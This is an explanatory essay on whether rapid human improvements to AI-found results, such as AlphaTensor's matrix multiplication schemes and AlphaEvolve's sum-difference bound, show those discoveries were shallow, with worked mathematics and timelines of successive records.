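# Does quick improvement by people show that AI-discovered algorithms were shallow?

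## What is the dispute, and what would make a discovery shallow?

Since 2022, AI systems have found algorithms and mathematical constructions that beat the best known, and researchers have often matched, simplified or improved these results soon after publication. In October 2022, for example, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its system AlphaTensor had found a way to multiply two 5-by-5 matrices with 96 multiplications, two fewer than the record, in an arithmetic whose only numbers are 0 and 1. Three days later, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication*, reduced the count to 95.

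Specialists disagree about what such episodes reveal. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, thought the AlphaTensor result "a little overhyped", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*. The mathematician J. M. Landsberg went further, telling Mackenzie (2023), in *After Artificial Intelligence Breaks Longstanding Matrix Multiplication Records, Humans Quickly Do Better*, that the work had drawn interest to the problem without advancing scientific knowledge. Michael Littman of Brown University compared people's quick improvement on the result to what followed the first mile run in under four minutes, when many other runners managed it too. On his comparison, the speed of the improvement reflects what people had just learned and is weak evidence about how hard the result was to find the first time.

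A follow-up here is any later work that matches, simplifies or strengthens a published result. It strengthens the result if it gets a better number, as with the step from 96 to 95, or proves a more general theorem. It simplifies the result if it gets the same result by an easier method.

### Multiplication schemes and their exponents

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that solves every instance of a problem, and a better one usually needs fewer steps. Many of the AI discoveries are algorithms for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B. For example, the top right entry of a 2-by-2 product is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Computing all four entries this way takes eight multiplications, and the textbook method for n-by-n matrices takes n³.

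In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do the 2-by-2 case with seven. His scheme first forms these products:

- S₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- S₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- S₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- S₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- S₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- S₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- S₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of AB come from adding and subtracting these products. The top row is S₁ + S₄ − S₅ + S₇ and S₃ + S₅, and the bottom row is S₂ + S₄ and S₁ − S₂ + S₃ + S₆. Anyone can check an entry by hand. For example, S₃ + S₅ expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, and the middle terms cancel to leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the correct top right entry. A multiplication scheme is a recipe of this kind for matrices of a fixed size, with a stated number of multiplications.

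Saving one multiplication in eight is worth the extra additions because the scheme can be applied recursively. In every product the a's are on the left and the b's are on the right, so the scheme still works when the entries are themselves matrices. To multiply two N-by-N matrices, one cuts each into four blocks, forms seven products of half-size blocks, and computes each of those products in the same way. If N = 2ᴸ, the process ends after L levels with 7ᴸ ordinary multiplications. Since L = log₂ N, this is N^(log₂ 7), or about N^2.807. The additions do not change this growth rate. As *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) explains, level k has 7ᵏ subproblems, each with additions on blocks of about 4ᴸ⁻ᵏ entries. The total is a geometric series dominated by its last term, so it is within a constant factor of 7ᴸ.

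The same argument covers any scheme that multiplies n-by-n matrices with r multiplications. After L levels, N = nᴸ and the count is rᴸ, so the exponent is logₙ r. Applying Strassen's scheme twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and log₄ 49 is again 2.807. A scheme with 47, which AlphaTensor found for the arithmetic of 0 and 1, gives 2.777. For 5-by-5 matrices, 98, 96 and 95 multiplications give 2.849, 2.836 and 2.829, all worse than Strassen. A 5-by-5 scheme would need 91 or fewer to beat Strassen, so neither AlphaTensor's 5-by-5 record nor its successor offered a faster way to multiply large matrices.

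Theorists care most about the matrix multiplication exponent, the number ω such that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω operations. Every scheme that works for ordinary numbers gives an upper bound on ω. By 2022, algebraic methods of a different kind had lowered that bound to about 2.37, though only for impractically large matrices. AlphaTensor's schemes did not lower it further.

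### From scored search to whole proofs

Good schemes are hard to find but easy to check. Each step of a search can involve more than 10¹² choices even in fairly simple cases, according to Quanta Magazine, but a program can immediately expand a finished scheme and compare it with the correct product. A program that checks and grades candidate answers in this way is an automatic scorer, and it lets an AI system search by trial and error. AlphaTensor treated the search as a single-player game. The game started with a three-dimensional array of numbers that encoded the multiplication task. Each move subtracted one simple component from the array and corresponded to one multiplication. The game ended when only zeros remained, and the system earned more reward for finishing in fewer moves.

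AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind described in 2025, applies the idea to any problem for which a user can write a scorer and supply a starting program, however crude. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which the system draws an earlier program from a database, adds others as inspiration, prompts a language model to change the code, runs the changed program through the scorer and stores it with its score. They tried more than 50 mathematical problems, matched the best known construction on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. They also name the dependence on a scorer as a limitation, since it excludes tasks that need experiments by hand. The scorer matters for the dispute because, once it exists, any ordinary search program can attack the same problem, and one can ask whether the AI was necessary.

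A theorem about all inputs can't be reached through such step-by-step improvements in a score. Running examples cannot establish that an algorithm stays fast on every large input, and a partial proof earns no partial score. In 2026 language models began to write complete proofs of this type. One of them settled the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes that model as general-purpose, without added machinery for searching through proof strategies. Anthropic's model Claude found a faster algorithm for two textbook problems, 3SUM (deciding whether three numbers in a list sum to zero) and all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, it did so without human input, in a session meant to improve some cryptographic constructions. The proof checker Lean later certified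 the main theorems, but such a checker accepts or rejects a finished proof and does not score partial progress.

### Four senses of "shallow"

A discovery is shallow if it needed so little new insight that modest effort by people or a simple program would have produced it. In practice, the charge of shallowness covers four different claims.

The mildest version of the charge is that the AI succeeded because hardly anybody had tried. Kauers and Moosbauer had not searched for 4-by-4 schemes before AlphaTensor, because they believed that two rounds of Strassen could not be beaten. A problem's fame is also a poor measure of how much time people have spent on it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggested to Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which helps it keep that reputation.

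Someone who calls a discovery shallow may instead mean that a search using little compute would have found it. A small computer found the 95-multiplication scheme in a few seconds, but it started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme. The relevant measure is how much compute a search would need from the starting points people had before the AI result.

A different complaint is that the AI only combined known ideas, though choosing among known ideas can be most of the difficulty. The 3SUM algorithm modifies a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and relies on a 1981 identity of Arnold Schönhage, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the unit distance proof also used existing tools, in an area where their use was new. In The Decoder's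 *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Will Sawin explains that the natural generalisation led back to Erdős's old bound, and that the step that worked had not been obvious to anyone.

Finally, a result may have little practical effect. The starkest example is the refutation in October 2026 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that 3-SAT, a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas, needs time exponential in the number of variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Majdoddin (2026) improved a separate algorithm from Anthropic in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but still put the point where it gains an advantage at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses for one version of the problem, far more than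 there are atoms in the observable universe. The theoretical effect was large, however. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds had rested on the hypothesis.

A result can have any of these properties without the others. The 3SUM algorithm uses old ideas and has no practical use so far, but people had worked on the problem for decades. Of the four claims, the claim that a result took little searching to find is closest to the definition of a shallow discovery. Little prior effort and familiar ideas make it more likely that a discovery was shallow, but they don't prove it. A result's practical effect has almost nothing to do with how much insight it took.

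### Three readings of a quick follow-up

On the neglect reading, the AI found easy gains because few people had worked on the problem, and the follow-up came quickly because there was more of the same to pick up. The pointing reading holds that the AI result showed people a fruitful direction, which they then followed quickly. According to the compression reading, the AI did in a short time what people would have done anyway. Each leads one to expect different facts about a case:

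| Question about the case | Neglect | Pointing | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do follow-ups start from the AI's answer? | They need not | Yes, or from the news that a better answer exists | They need not, since the work was already under way |
| Had people worked on the problem? | Very little | Perhaps a great deal, in other directions | Yes, and recently |
| Do simple methods also succeed? | Yes, from old starting points | Only with the AI result as a guide | Yes, or the specialists' usual methods do |
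| Were people already close? | No, because few were trying | No, although some had tried | Yes |

Real cases can fit more than one column. Kauers and Moosbauer were already running their own search for multiplication schemes when AlphaTensor appeared, which fits the compression reading, but they reached 95 multiplications for 5-by-5 matrices by starting from AlphaTensor's scheme, which fits the pointing reading. "Pointing" can mean supplying a scheme to start from or showing that a certain number of multiplications is possible. For 4-by-4 matrices, they started from the textbook method, which uses 64 multiplications, and found a new scheme with 47, taking from AlphaTensor only the knowledge that 47 was possible.

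The neglect and compression readings are easy to confuse because both imply that the AI result took no exceptional ability. They differ on what would have happened without it. On the compression reading, specialists were already close and would soon have found the result themselves, while on the neglect reading nobody was looking, so even an easy result might have gone undiscovered for decades.

### Release-to-match time and counterfactual lead

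Release-to-match time is the time between the publication of the AI result and the first follow-up that equals or beats it. It features heavily in the argument because measuring it takes only two dates. Counterfactual lead is how much longer people would have needed to reach the result if the AI result had never appeared. No one can observe this directly, because the AI result did appear and those people read it.

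The two quantities can differ greatly. The best count for 4-by-4 matrices had been 49 multiplications since 1969. AlphaTensor lowered it to 47 for the arithmetic of 0 and 1, and a week of computing then gave Kauers and Moosbauer their own method with 47. The short time between the two results does not show that people were about to reach 47 without AlphaTensor. The 53 years before AlphaTensor's result do not measure its lead either, because the lead counts only the further time people would have needed. If Kauers and Moosbauer had happened to try the 4-by-4 case that winter, the lead would have been a few months.

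A quick follow-up puts an upper limit on the AI's counterfactual lead only if its authors worked independently of the AI result. This means they did not use the answer, did not know that an improvement existed, and did not turn to the problem because it was in the news. They would then have finished on the same day without the AI result, so the lead can be no longer than the time between the result's release and the follow-up that matched it.

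The speed of human improvement is even harder to measure in recent cases, because the people who follow up now use AI themselves. Karingula and Lovett (2026) worked with a swarm of AI agents and ChatGPT on *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, and Majdoddin wrote with Claude. Counting from publication can also miss earlier improvements. Anthropic gave the 3SUM algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026, and they had simplified and strengthened it before anything was made public.

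The dispute is still about the counterfactual lead, meaning how much sooner results arrive because of AI. That lead determines whether AI speeds up research, and a follow-up three days later doesn't show how large it was. Evidence about the lead has to come from what people had tried, how fast records were falling beforehand, and whether anyone reached the same result independently.

### The cases in brief

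| Date of AI result | AI result | Follow-up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | AlphaTensor: 5-by-5 matrices over 0 and 1 in 96 multiplications | 95 multiplications, Kauers and Moosbauer | 3 days |
| October 2022 | AlphaTensor: 4-by-4 matrices over 0 and 1 in 47 multiplications | A different scheme with 47, Kauers and Moosbauer | A week of computing |
| October 2022 | AlphaTensor: 4-by-5 times 5-by-4 matrices in 63 multiplications | 62 multiplications, reported by Mackenzie | Within a week |
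| 2026, before August | OpenAI model: disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Substantially stronger result by mathematicians | Within weeks |
| 5 October 2026 | Claude: faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP | Simpler proof with weaker exponents, Karingula and Lovett | 9 days |
| 26 October 2026 (OpenAI) | OpenAI and Anthropic models: refutations of ETH | Anthropic's algorithm wins at smaller sizes, Majdoddin | 4 days after OpenAI's announcement |

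## Did people need AlphaTensor's answer in order to beat it?

Kauers and Moosbauer needed AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme to reach 95 multiplications for 5-by-5 matrices in October 2022. They did not need AlphaTensor's schemes for their results on other matrix sizes, and a team in Tokyo later got below 95 without using those schemes. Kauers and Moosbauer's search program can start from any correct scheme, so we can measure fairly directly how much AlphaTensor's answer helped them by comparing the program's results from different starting points.

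The record that AlphaTensor broke was less than two years old. *The tensor rank of 5×5 matrices multiplication is bounded by 98* (Sedoglavic and Smirnov, 2021) gives a way to multiply a 3-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix with 58 multiplications. That covers three rows of a 5-by-5 product. The other two rows take 40 multiplications by a method that John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr published in 1971, which makes 98. This scheme works for ordinary numbers, while AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme and the 95-multiplication scheme that followed work only in arithmetic modulo 2.

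### Why these records do not carry over to ordinary numbers

Arithmetic modulo 2 replaces every whole number with its remainder after division by 2, so even numbers become 0 and odd numbers become 1. Since 1 + 1 = 0, anything added to itself gives 0, and subtraction is the same as addition.

A scheme with whole-number coefficients always works modulo 2 as well, because each coefficient can be replaced by its remainder. But a scheme that works modulo 2 may fail for ordinary numbers. For example, it might produce the correct entry plus an unwanted 2a₁₁b₁₂, which vanishes modulo 2 but otherwise makes the answer wrong. Sometimes changing some plus signs to minus signs repairs the scheme by making the two unwanted copies cancel. Strassen's scheme, for instance, has only plus signs when written modulo 2, and restoring the minus signs gives a scheme that works for all numbers.

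A standard procedure, Hensel lifting, tests whether such a repair exists. It solves for a scheme that is correct modulo 4 and agrees with the original modulo 2, then for one correct modulo 8, and so on. Each step requires solving a set of linear equations. If the equations for the first step have no solution, no whole-number scheme agrees with the original modulo 2.

In *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, the December paper that explained their method, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) applied this test to more than 100,000 schemes they had found with 47 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices and more than 30,000 with 95 for 5-by-5 matrices. Every one failed at the first step. A 5-by-5 scheme with 97 multiplications passed, breaking Sedoglavic and Smirnov's record of 98 for ordinary numbers. AlphaTensor had not improved on that record, so people made the first advance after 2021 in ordinary 5-by-5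 multiplication.

### How a flip changes a scheme

AlphaTensor builds a scheme from nothing, one product at a time. Kauers and Moosbauer instead take a complete, correct list of products, with instructions for which entries of the result each one goes into, and alter it in small steps. If two products share a factor, they can shift part of one into the other, a step they call a flip. Take two products from the textbook method, where c₁₁ and c₁₂ are entries of the result:

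| | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | a₁₁b₁₁, added to c₁₁ | a₁₁b₁₂, added to c₁₂ |
| After the flip | a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂), added to c₁₁ | a₁₁b₁₂, added to c₁₂ and subtracted from c₁₁ |

After the flip, c₁₁ receives a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₁₂, which equals what it received before. There are still two multiplications, so a flip alone doesn't save any. After many flips, however, a scheme may contain the three products a₁₁b₁₁, a₁₁b₁₂ and a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂). The last is the sum of the other two, so that multiplication can be removed, which is called a reduction.

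The program, which uses no machine learning, makes random flips until a reduction becomes possible, then continues from the shorter scheme. The flip graph is the network of all correct schemes, linked by flips and reductions. For 2-by-2 matrices, eight steps lead from the textbook method to Strassen's scheme. For 3-by-3 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer examined nearly 600,000 schemes four steps from the textbook method and could not shorten any of them. Yet more than 95% of their random walks of ten million steps got down to 23 multiplications, the record since 1976. For larger matrices, they kept a pool of 20,000 schemes at each length and ran walks from random members of the pool until they had 20,000 schemes that were one multiplication shorter.

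### One program, two starting points

In their October note, Kauers and Moosbauer did not say how far their technique could get on 5-by-5 matrices without AlphaTensor's scheme. In their December paper, they reported getting down to 97 multiplications from the textbook method, one more than AlphaTensor, whereas starting from AlphaTensor's scheme had led them to 95 within seconds. AlphaTensor's scheme therefore saved them two multiplications, as many as AlphaTensor had taken off the old record. Of all the evidence from 2022, this comparison favours the pointing reading most clearly, because AlphaTensor gave people a scheme to improve, and their technique could not yet produce one as good from the old starting point.

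This is probably because a walk made only of flips and reductions can never go back to a longer scheme, so it can get stuck in a region from which it can't reach a shorter one. AlphaTensor's scheme lay in a region that the walks from the textbook method had not found. It was also not fully optimised, since seconds of random flips were enough to shorten it. The quick step from 96 to 95 thus shows that AlphaTensor's search leaves easy local improvements undone, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard it was to get to 96.

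For other sizes, the textbook method was a good enough starting point. The paper covers all 20 combinations of matrix sizes with sides from two to five, and in 19 of them, walks from the textbook method matched or beat the best known count. They matched AlphaTensor's records of 47 multiplications for 3-by-4 times 4-by-5 matrices and 76 for 4-by-5 times 5-by-5. For 4-by-4 times 4-by-5, AlphaTensor had lowered the record by one, to 63. Kauers and Moosbauer, whose October note had no scheme for this size, reached 60 modulo 2 and 62 for ordinary numbers. Mackenzie's news article also gives 62, for 4-by-5 times 5-by-4, which is the same problem with the roles of the matrices exchanged.

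It is hard to give AlphaTensor any credit for the count of 60. The walks did not start from its scheme, and knowing that 63 was possible gave no reason to expect 60. The two mathematicians were already searching for multiplication schemes before October, so this result fits the compression reading best. AlphaTensor's publicity may have made them work faster, but they would probably have found a record for this size anyway.

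The evidence from the 4-by-4 case is more mixed. The collection of more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications suggests that such schemes are common and can be found with a suitable search, which favours the neglect reading. But Kauers and Moosbauer tried this size only after the news from AlphaTensor. Their flip method was also new in 2022, so the fact that a program can use it to reach 47 from the standard school method is weaker evidence than it may seem about what people could have found in 2021.

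### Passing AlphaTensor from the textbook method

In *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (December 2023), Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima removed the need for AlphaTensor's 5-by-5 scheme by starting from the textbook method and reaching 94 multiplications modulo 2 on a single processor thread. They changed the search in two ways. When a walk had gone too long without a reduction, they let it take a step that adds a multiplication, so that it could leave a dead end. They also began by allowing flips only within the small part of the scheme that multiplies a 2-by-2 block, then widened that part in stages.

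The restriction made the larger difference at the start. In their tests, a plain random walk of 100 million steps never got below the textbook method's 125 multiplications, apparently because it had so many flips to choose from that it rarely found a reduction. With the restriction, the count began to fall after about a hundred steps. The same program, again working modulo 2 and starting from the textbook method, found a way to multiply 4-by-5 by 5-by-5 matrices with 73 multiplications, compared with AlphaTensor's 76.

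People passed AlphaTensor's 5-by-5 record of 96 three days after its release by using its scheme, and about 14 months after its release without using it. The longer figure is the better guide to AlphaTensor's lead at this size, but it is still not the counterfactual lead. Arai and colleagues knew that 95 was possible and compared their results with AlphaTensor's throughout. Without that target, they might have taken longer or not tried at all. However, Kauers and Moosbauer might have pushed their own search below 97 sooner if they had not already had a 95. The 2023 result does establish that the later records did not depend on a special insight from AlphaTensor, since a modest extension of the existing search was enough.

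Moosbauer and Poole (2025), in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, then brought the count down to 93. They searched only among schemes that, like Strassen's, stay the same when the left factors, the right factors and the output instructions exchange places in rotation. Each flip in such a scheme brings two more with it, and there are far fewer schemes to search. They did not start from AlphaTensor's scheme either. They fixed three symmetric products by guesswork, filled in the rest with textbook products and correction terms, and reached 93 within minutes on a laptop. The resulting scheme also passed the lifting test, so it works for ordinary numbers.

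The 5-by-5 record has changed as follows. The last column gives the exponent that each scheme yields when applied recursively to large matrices.

| Published | Multiplications | Found by | Starting point | Valid for | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 98 | Sedoglavic and Smirnov | Combination of smaller schemes | All numbers | 2.849 |
| October 2022 | 96 | AlphaTensor | None, built product by product | Modulo 2 | 2.836 |
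| October 2022 | 95 | Kauers and Moosbauer | AlphaTensor's scheme | Modulo 2 | 2.829 |
| December 2022 | 97 | Kauers and Moosbauer | Textbook method | All numbers | 2.842 |
| December 2023 | 94 | Arai and colleagues | Textbook method | Modulo 2 | 2.823 |
| February 2025 | 93 | Moosbauer and Poole | Symmetric variant of the textbook method | All numbers | 2.816 |

### How large were the gains?

AlphaTensor cut the multiplications in 5-by-5 schemes by about 2%, which lowered the exponent by about 0.013. The October follow-up cut them by about another 1%, which lowered the exponent by a further 0.006 or so. No scheme in the table beats Strassen's exponent of 2.807. Both gains were small and neither rested on a new idea about why matrix multiplication can be fast, so the episode is weak evidence about whether AI or people had deep insight.

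AlphaTensor's 4-by-4 scheme was a larger gain, since its exponent of 2.777 beats Strassen's, although only modulo 2. Multiplying two 1024-by-1024 matrices means applying the scheme at five levels, which needs 47⁵, or about 229 million, multiplications. That is 19% fewer than the 49⁵, or about 282 million, that Strassen's method needs. The human follow-up matched the count of 47 but did not lower it. The advance was still modest by the standards of theory, since Victor Pan had published an algorithm with a lower exponent, about 2.773, in 1982.

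With rectangular matrices, people gained more than AlphaTensor had. A scheme for 4-by-4 times 4-by-5 matrices has two rotated versions, and applying all three together multiplies 80-by-80 matrices, because 4 × 4 × 5 = 80. If the original scheme uses r multiplications, the combined one uses r³, so the exponent is log₈₀ r³. The old record of 64 gives 2.847 and AlphaTensor's 63 gives 2.836, both worse than Strassen's 1969 method. Kauers and Moosbauer started from the textbook method and found a scheme with 60, which gives 2.803, slightly better than Strassen's. By the same calculation, going from 76 to 73 multiplications for 4-by-5 times 5-by-5 matrices lowers the exponent from 2.821 to 2.795. Both follow-up schemes therefore beat Strassen's method for large matrices modulo 2, which the earlier schemes for these sizes did not, but they remain behind the 47-multiplication scheme.

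These comparisons make it hard to rank the two sides by the size of their improvements. Within the same two months, AlphaTensor was ahead by two multiplications on 4-by-4 matrices and behind by three on a neighbouring rectangular size. Whether people quickly improved on its result at any one size would be a poor basis for judging the system as a whole.

### Where the records stand now

The record for 5-by-5 matrices is 93 multiplications, both modulo 2 and for ordinary numbers, and later work builds on it. Université de Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in an online catalogue of known schemes, joins a 5-by-5 scheme with 93 multiplications to another with 110 to multiply 5-by-5 by 5-by-11 matrices with 203. The catalogue also lists a 127-multiplication scheme for 5-by-5 times 5-by-7 matrices, which Manuel Kauers and Isaac Wood published in May 2025 as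 a consequence of the symmetric search. It still attributes a 76-multiplication scheme for 4-by-5 times 5-by-5 matrices to AlphaTensor.

The record for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices depends on the arithmetic. For ordinary numbers, it was 49 multiplications until 2025. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (Wood, 2025) cites an algorithm from that year by Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic that needs 48 multiplications and no complex numbers, giving an exponent of 2.792. Modulo 2, AlphaTensor's 47 remains the record after four years, according to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026).

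People searched a great deal in those four years, with much better tools. Symmetry, which helped so much with 5-by-5 matrices, did not help with 4-by-4 ones. Moosbauer and Poole found no symmetric 4-by-4 scheme with fewer than 49 multiplications, so a search confined to such schemes would have missed AlphaTensor's 47. Unrestricted search has become very fast. Medley and colleagues, using one Nvidia H200 data-centre processor, got from the textbook method to 47 in all ten of their runs, in about 40 seconds on average. They also lowered the record for 7-by-7 matrices modulo 2 from 248 to 245, but did not get below 47 for 4-by-4.

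The 40-second run is evidence that a simple program could reach 47, which supports the neglect reading. It does not show that 47 was easy to reach in early 2022, when nobody had published the flip method and this processor did not exist. Nobody has improved on 47 since then, which suggests that AlphaTensor's 4-by-4 scheme may already be as short as a scheme modulo 2 can be. Its 5-by-5 scheme, by contrast, was unfinished, and people could shorten it in seconds.

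## Were the problems neglected ones with easy gains left?

At least one of the problems was neglected and had easy gains left. In May 2025, DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had improved a bound in number theory that had stood since 2007. Eight days later, Robert Gerbicz more than doubled the improvement without using AlphaEvolve's answer. He added one elementary idea to the 2007 method, and his program passed AlphaEvolve's bound in less than a second. People had already worked much more on some of AlphaEvolve's other problems than on others, and it gained little or nothing on the most famous ones.

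### A bound from a single set

For two finite sets of whole numbers A and B, the set A + B contains every sum a + b, and A − B contains every difference a − b. Differences usually outnumber sums, because 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 are equal while 1 − 3 and 3 − 1 are not. Gyarmati, Hennecart and Ruzsa (2007), in *Sums and differences of finite sets*, asked how far apart the two counts can get. Writing |X| for the number of elements in X, they looked for the largest exponent θ such that arbitrarily large sets satisfy

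|A + B| ≤ K|A| and |A − B| ≥ c|A + B|^θ,

where K is a fixed number above 1 and c depends only on K. Any θ above 1 means that differences can outnumber sums by an ever larger factor as the sets grow. They proved that θ cannot exceed 4/3.

They also showed that any finite set U of non-negative integers that contains 0 gives a lower bound:

θ ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 max U + 1),

where max U is the largest element. Take U = {0, 1, 3}. Its sums are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and its differences are the seven integers from −3 to 3. Since 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, the bound is 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079.

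The formula comes from using the elements of U as digits. Let s be the number of sums, d the number of differences and q = 2 max U + 1. B is the set of all k-digit numbers in base q whose digits belong to U. Adding two of these digits never causes a carry, so B + B has sᵏ elements, and B − B has dᵏ. A contains a run of roughly qᵏ consecutive integers and about (q/s)ᵏ copies of B, placed far apart. Adding B to the copies gives about (q/s)ᵏ × sᵏ = qᵏ sums, so A + B is larger than A by at most a constant factor. Subtracting B from the copies gives about (qd/s)ᵏ differences. For U = {0, 1, 3}, there are about 7ᵏ sums and 8.17ᵏ differences, and log 8.17 divided by log 7 is again about 1.079.

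A good U therefore has many differences, few sums and a small maximum. A program can compute all three for any set it can list, so the problem suits automatic scoring.

### From 1.14465 to 1.173077

Gyarmati and her colleagues began with an exhaustive computer search of sets of up to 11 elements. The best was {0, 1, 3, 6, 13, 17, 21}, with 26 sums and 39 differences, which gives 1.1078. To improve on this, they took every list of m non-negative integers with a total of at most L, and turned each list into one integer by treating its entries as digits with suitable place values. With m = 11 and L = 7, this gave 1.14465.

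AlphaEvolve searched freely for any set with a high score instead of following the recipe. It found a set of 2,003 integers that gives 1.1479. A longer run produced a related set of 54,265 integers that gives 1.1584.

Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, found some waste in the recipe. A single entry can be as large as L, so the basic version needs each place value to be about 2L times the one before, or different lists would give the same integer. But the average entry is at most L/m. Gerbicz therefore capped every entry at 5, so that a factor of 11 is enough. With 80 entries and a total of at most 64, the factor drops from about 128 to 11, which halves the denominator in the formula. The cap removes some sums and differences, but the formula depends on the logarithms of their counts, which hardly change. These values give 1.162997, and the search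 that found them took less than a second on one processor core.

Gerbicz then moved to lists of 81,411 entries with a total of at most 65,536. The resulting set has more than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ elements, too many for any computer to list, so he derived formulas for the number of sums and differences. Evaluating these exactly took about 15 hours and gave 1.173050. He expected larger lists to add less than 0.0001. Zheng (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets*, confirmed this by calculating that the construction approaches a limit of 1.173077 as the lists grow, and that the best cap is indeed 5.

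| Date | Lower bound on θ | Found by | Size of U | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 1.07922 | Ruzsa | 3 | |
| 2007 | 1.14465 | Gyarmati and colleagues | About 30,000 | 0.06543 |
| 14 May 2025 | 1.1584 | AlphaEvolve | 54,265 | 0.01375 |
| 22 May 2025 | 1.173050 | Gerbicz | More than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ | 0.01465 |
| 2 June 2025 | 1.173077 | Zheng | Grows without limit | 0.00003 |

AlphaEvolve closed about 7% of the gap between the 2007 record and the upper limit of 4/3, and Gerbicz closed about another 8%. But bounds from the formula cannot exceed 5/4, and the two steps closed 13% and 14% of the gap between the 2007 record and that limit. Both gains were much smaller than the one in 2007. *The Gyamarti-Hennecart-Ruzsa sum-difference constant*, a page in an online collection of mathematical constants, still listed Zheng's bound as the record in April 2026.

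Soon after Gerbicz's paper appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao, who worked with DeepMind on AlphaEvolve's problems, contrasted AlphaEvolve's unconstrained search with Gerbicz's return to a modified version of the original construction. He thought it a mistake to describe the exchange in terms of winners and losers. In his view, the strength of such a tool is "breadth rather than depth", since it can scan many problems for places where the published record could be improved, and experts can then concentrate on those. On this view, AlphaEvolve's set showed that 1.14465 could be beaten, but Gerbicz took the recipe for a larger improvement from a paper that had been in print for 18 years.

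This is pointing of the weakest kind, since Gerbicz needed only the news. Everything else about the case is what the neglect reading predicts.

### Signs of neglect

Neglect can explain a quick improvement only if there is evidence for it other than how easy the improvement was. Signs that can be checked beforehand are a long time since the last published attempt, few papers on the exact question, and little computing power used on it. A long gap is unreliable evidence by itself, since a record may just as easily be old because the problem is hard.

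The sums-and-differences exponent shows all three signs. Nobody published an improvement between 2007 and 2025. The 2007 search was exhaustive only for sets of up to 11 elements, and for larger sets the paper reports a handful from the recipe. A desktop computer of 2007 could surely have run Gerbicz's one-second search within minutes.

The wider subject had received plenty of attention, though. Ruzsa (2016), in *More differences than multiple sums*, remarks that much had been written about comparing A + A with A − A for a single set, and that the best exponents were still those of Freiman and Pigaev. *Small Sets with Large Difference Sets* (2017) notes that the best lower bounds on |A + A| in terms of |A − A| had not changed for more than 40 years. So there were specialists who could have improved the 2007 bound, but they seem to have been working on other problems or to have seen little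 value in a slight improvement.

By the definition used here, a lower bound of 1.1584 was a shallow discovery, because a simple program with one extra idea would have produced it from a starting point available in 2007. The extra idea is an elementary observation about averages, and Gerbicz worked it out, programmed it and wrote it up within eight days of the announcement. Both facts weaken the objection that the idea looks easy only in hindsight.

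A companion problem reverses the question and asks how far sums can outnumber differences in a single set. It uses the ratio

C(A) = log(|A + A|/|A|) / log(|A − A|/|A|),

which cannot exceed 2. AlphaEvolve's team took as the record a 17-element set from 1973 with a ratio of 1.0598, and AlphaEvolve raised this to 1.1219. But Lin and Li (2026), in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, point out that David Penman and Matthew Wells had already published a construction with at least 1.1259 in 2013. Even a team that included Tao had missed it. On a neglected problem, people may overlook earlier solutions as well as easy improvements, and an apparent AI record may not be one.

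Lin and Li then proved that the ratio can get as close to 2 as one likes. An AI agent called Hyra developed the construction in about 24 hours, and the two researchers checked and corrected the argument. Almost the whole distance from 1.06 to 2 had been open since 1973, but a neglected problem with that much room for improvement can still need a good idea. Several AI systems had already searched for sets with a high score, and their published results were between about 1.08 and 1.145. Lin and Li explain that their own scorer had to list every element of a set, which limited how large a set the search could reach. They got past this by letting the agent propose constructions and arguments in words, with a language model as judge.

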